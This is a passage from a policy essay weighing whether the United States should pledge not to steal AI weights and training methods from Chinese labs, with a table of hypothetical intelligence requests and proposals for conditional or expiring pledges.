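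| Copy the weights of an unreleased model so that government experts can test it for dangerous abilities | Probably allowed | The weights are a trade secret, but the purpose is still national security. |
| Copy a training method and give it to an American company so that it can sell a better chatbot | Barred | The purpose is competitive advantage. |
| Copy the same method and give it to an American company that is building a model for the military | Unclear, but probably allowed | The purpose is national security, but the company could also use the method in the products it sells. |

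The agency would also have to meet the order's tests of necessity and proportionality, which would make it hard to justify breaking into a company to copy weights the company had already published. If a human source took the method from the lab, only the older, unwritten policy would apply.

The request to test an unreleased model shows a gap in the rule. The order limits why an agency may collect trade secrets but says less about what the agency may do with those it already has. After the tests, the weights would still be on a government computer, and an American company might ask for them. A president who kept to the long-standing policy would refuse, but the wording of the trade-secrets clause alone might not make clear whether the agency could share them.

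Giving stolen technology to a military contractor is a bigger problem in AI than in older industries. A stolen jet engine design is of limited use to a company that makes something else, but the same training method can improve a model that plans air raids and one that answers customers' emails. The contractor's engineers will still know the method when they return to commercial work. Military and commercial uses are already mixed in China. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that researchers there have trained defense systems on the outputs of commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If officials can call any general improvement in AI a military matter, the national security exception could cover almost everything the rule was meant to ban.

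### The case for restraint

Nobody prominent appears to have proposed that the United States make a one-sided pledge not to steal AI technology, so the arguments for one must come from the historical cases. Few people openly call for theft either. Mahmood writes that the government "must go on offense," but his five recommendations are for better defenses, protection for whistleblowers and a formal intelligence estimate of Chinese AI. Fedasiuk would sanction the worst distillers. Stewart Baker comes closest to endorsing theft, with his plan to share commercial secrets with American companies.

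The United States seems to have less to gain from stealing because it is ahead. It would often be taking technology its own companies have already surpassed, or model weights it could download for free. For a similar reason, the country gave up little when Stimson closed the Black Chamber in 1929.

The comparison is less convincing for training methods. Chinese labs have fewer chips, so they have a strong incentive to find ways to use them efficiently, and they may not publish everything they learn. Mahmood cites an estimate that Google alone has five times as much AI computing power as all Chinese organizations combined. If a Chinese lab discovered how to train models with 10 percent less computing power, the method would free five times as much capacity at Google as in all of China. A country that is ahead can therefore gain more from a rival's secret than the rival does. This was not true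 of diplomatic telegrams, which were mainly useful for dealing with the government that sent them.

The leader's labs also hold the secrets most worth stealing, so it has more to gain from a rule that everyone follows. A one-sided pledge protects American secrets only if it leads China to steal less, and China mostly ignored the American rule against commercial espionage. Restraint would more plausibly keep matters from getting worse. Mahmood fears that China may move from theft to sabotage, for example by deleting saved versions of a model during training. Chinese officials would find that step easier to justify if they had caught American spies copying models in Chinese labs.

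Restraint might also give American accusations more weight, both with China and with the other governments Washington is trying to convince. In April the State Department told its diplomats worldwide to raise the extraction of American models with their host governments, according to a Reuters report quoted in the introduction to Xiao's essay. China already accuses the United States of a double standard, on the grounds that American companies distill too. A leak showing that the NSA had taken DeepSeek's methods for an American company would be much stronger evidence. Such a theft might also be harder to keep quiet than a decrypted telegram, because the company's engineers would have to know the methods to use them.

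The existing rule provides most of this benefit. A new pledge would add to it only if it covered something the rule permits, such as giving stolen methods to military contractors. Even then, the 2015 agreement suggests that China responds more to the threat of sanctions than to American consistency.

Theft could also speed up a dangerous race. Toner notes that the leading companies themselves warn their systems might soon escape human control or help amateurs carry out biological attacks. A lab that expects a rival to steal its methods has less time to test a new model before the rival catches up. Stimson made a similar argument about the atomic bomb in 1945.

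This argument applies more clearly to theft by the country that is behind. If the leader steals, its lead grows, and the danger is that its rival becomes more afraid of losing. China might then bring its labs under tighter state control, which Mahmood already considers possible. But if Lohn is right that China is mainly trying to spread cheap AI widely, American theft may not change its plans much. A Chinese pledge about spying would do little to calm American fears either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," as Chen and Li quote him.

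### The case against restraint

China could not easily check whether the United States was keeping its word. Reading a lab's messages may leave no more trace than reading a telegram. Copying is sometimes easier to detect, because a model can carry signs of its origin. Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, and Mahmood notes that a DeepSeek model often told users it was ChatGPT. This does not prove that DeepSeek copied anything deliberately, since the internet is full of ChatGPT's text. Still, an American company that released a lightly modified copy of a secret Chinese model would risk getting caught.

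A stolen training method is much harder to recognize, because two labs can have the same idea independently. By the detection formula, restraint this hard to check lasts only between very patient governments. Officials who think the next few years will decide the competition are unlikely to be that patient.

China might also not reciprocate. Lohn remembers the optimism after Obama and Xi met in 2015 and says he hears less of it now. The Chinese government would have to restrain its companies as well as its spies, and it has reasons not to. According to AsiaOne, Chinese government documents encourage distillation because it makes AI cheaper for factories to use, though they do not tell companies to distill American models. China's foreign ministry regards the technique as normal, so it is unlikely to feel obliged to respond to American restraint.

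The most serious objection is that the United States could miss a dangerous advance. In June the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States and its four closest intelligence partners, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." Hughes might have accepted a slightly worse naval ratio if he had missed telegram number 700, whereas power companies would lose the time they needed to repair their networks if the United States failed to notice that a secret Chinese model could break into them.

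The American lead makes such a surprise less likely. Most dangerous abilities should appear in American models first, which would give the government some months to prepare for Chinese ones. But Toner warns that the government often doesn't know what American models can do, because the companies decide which test results to share. Requiring them to report these results would provide some of the warning that spying in China is meant to provide, with less diplomatic risk. Reporting would not help if a Chinese lab discovered something that American labs had missed, or secretly built a model for the army.

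The danger of surprise is therefore a strong reason to keep watching Chinese labs. It can also justify copying an unreleased model to test it, if there is no other way to learn what it can do. But it is no reason to give Chinese methods to American companies, because a company can profit from a stolen method without the government learning anything about the threat.

### What a pledge could say

An unconditional pledge to stop all spying on foreign AI labs would come closest to Stimson's maxim about trust, but it would also require the United States to give up the most. The country would lose watching, which is the kind of spying most useful for its safety and the kind China would find hardest to confirm had stopped. It might also lose sources inside Chinese labs that, like the codebreakers Friedman wrote about, it could not quickly replace. No one in the current debate seems to support such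 a pledge.

A narrower pledge would ban copying weights and methods but let agencies continue monitoring rivals. Of the four requests, they could still fulfill only the one for an estimate of a lab's abilities. If the pledge made no exception for a secret model that might be dangerous, a president would probably break it in an emergency. If it did make an exception, China could reasonably suspect that the United States would use it whenever convenient, and could point to the reported monitoring of Netanyahu.

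The United States could avoid much of this problem by barring its agencies from giving foreign weights or methods to any company, including military contractors. Agencies could still copy a model to test it, but would have to delete it afterward. These rules would close the two main gaps in the current one with little loss of intelligence about threats. The Pentagon would lose some help with its own models, but American companies already have the stronger ones. China still could not fully verify the promise, but the promise would cover the kind of theft most likely to show up in a product.

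The third possibility is a pledge that expires or depends on what China does. Goldsmith's 2013 suggestion of trading American limits for Chinese concessions was similar, and the conditional complaint process in the 2022 executive order offers a model. Such a pledge would be only partly one-sided, because the United States would act first but not continue indefinitely without a Chinese response.

The condition would have to be one that Americans could observe. They can't see whether Chinese spies have left their labs' networks, but their companies can count fraudulent accounts. The United States could therefore promise for one year not to give Chinese AI secrets to any American company, and renew the promise if China took action against companies that used fake accounts to distill American models. The count would be imperfect because distillers can hide behind intermediaries in other countries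 and the American companies have an interest in the result. Fedasiuk wants an independent body, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to verify the companies' accusations before the government imposes sanctions. The same body could check whether China had met the condition.

An expiry date would let Washington end its promise without proving a violation, and reconsider if China took the lead and had more secrets worth stealing. But Chinese officials would notice that the promise was due to end just when Washington might have more to gain by breaking it. They would also notice that, as in 2015, the United States was mostly offering to refrain from something it says it does not do. China would probably want more in return for policing its companies, such as a promise not to impose sanctions over distillation. Still, the offer would require little of the United States, and it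 would test whether the officials in Chengdu meant what they said about acting against theft.
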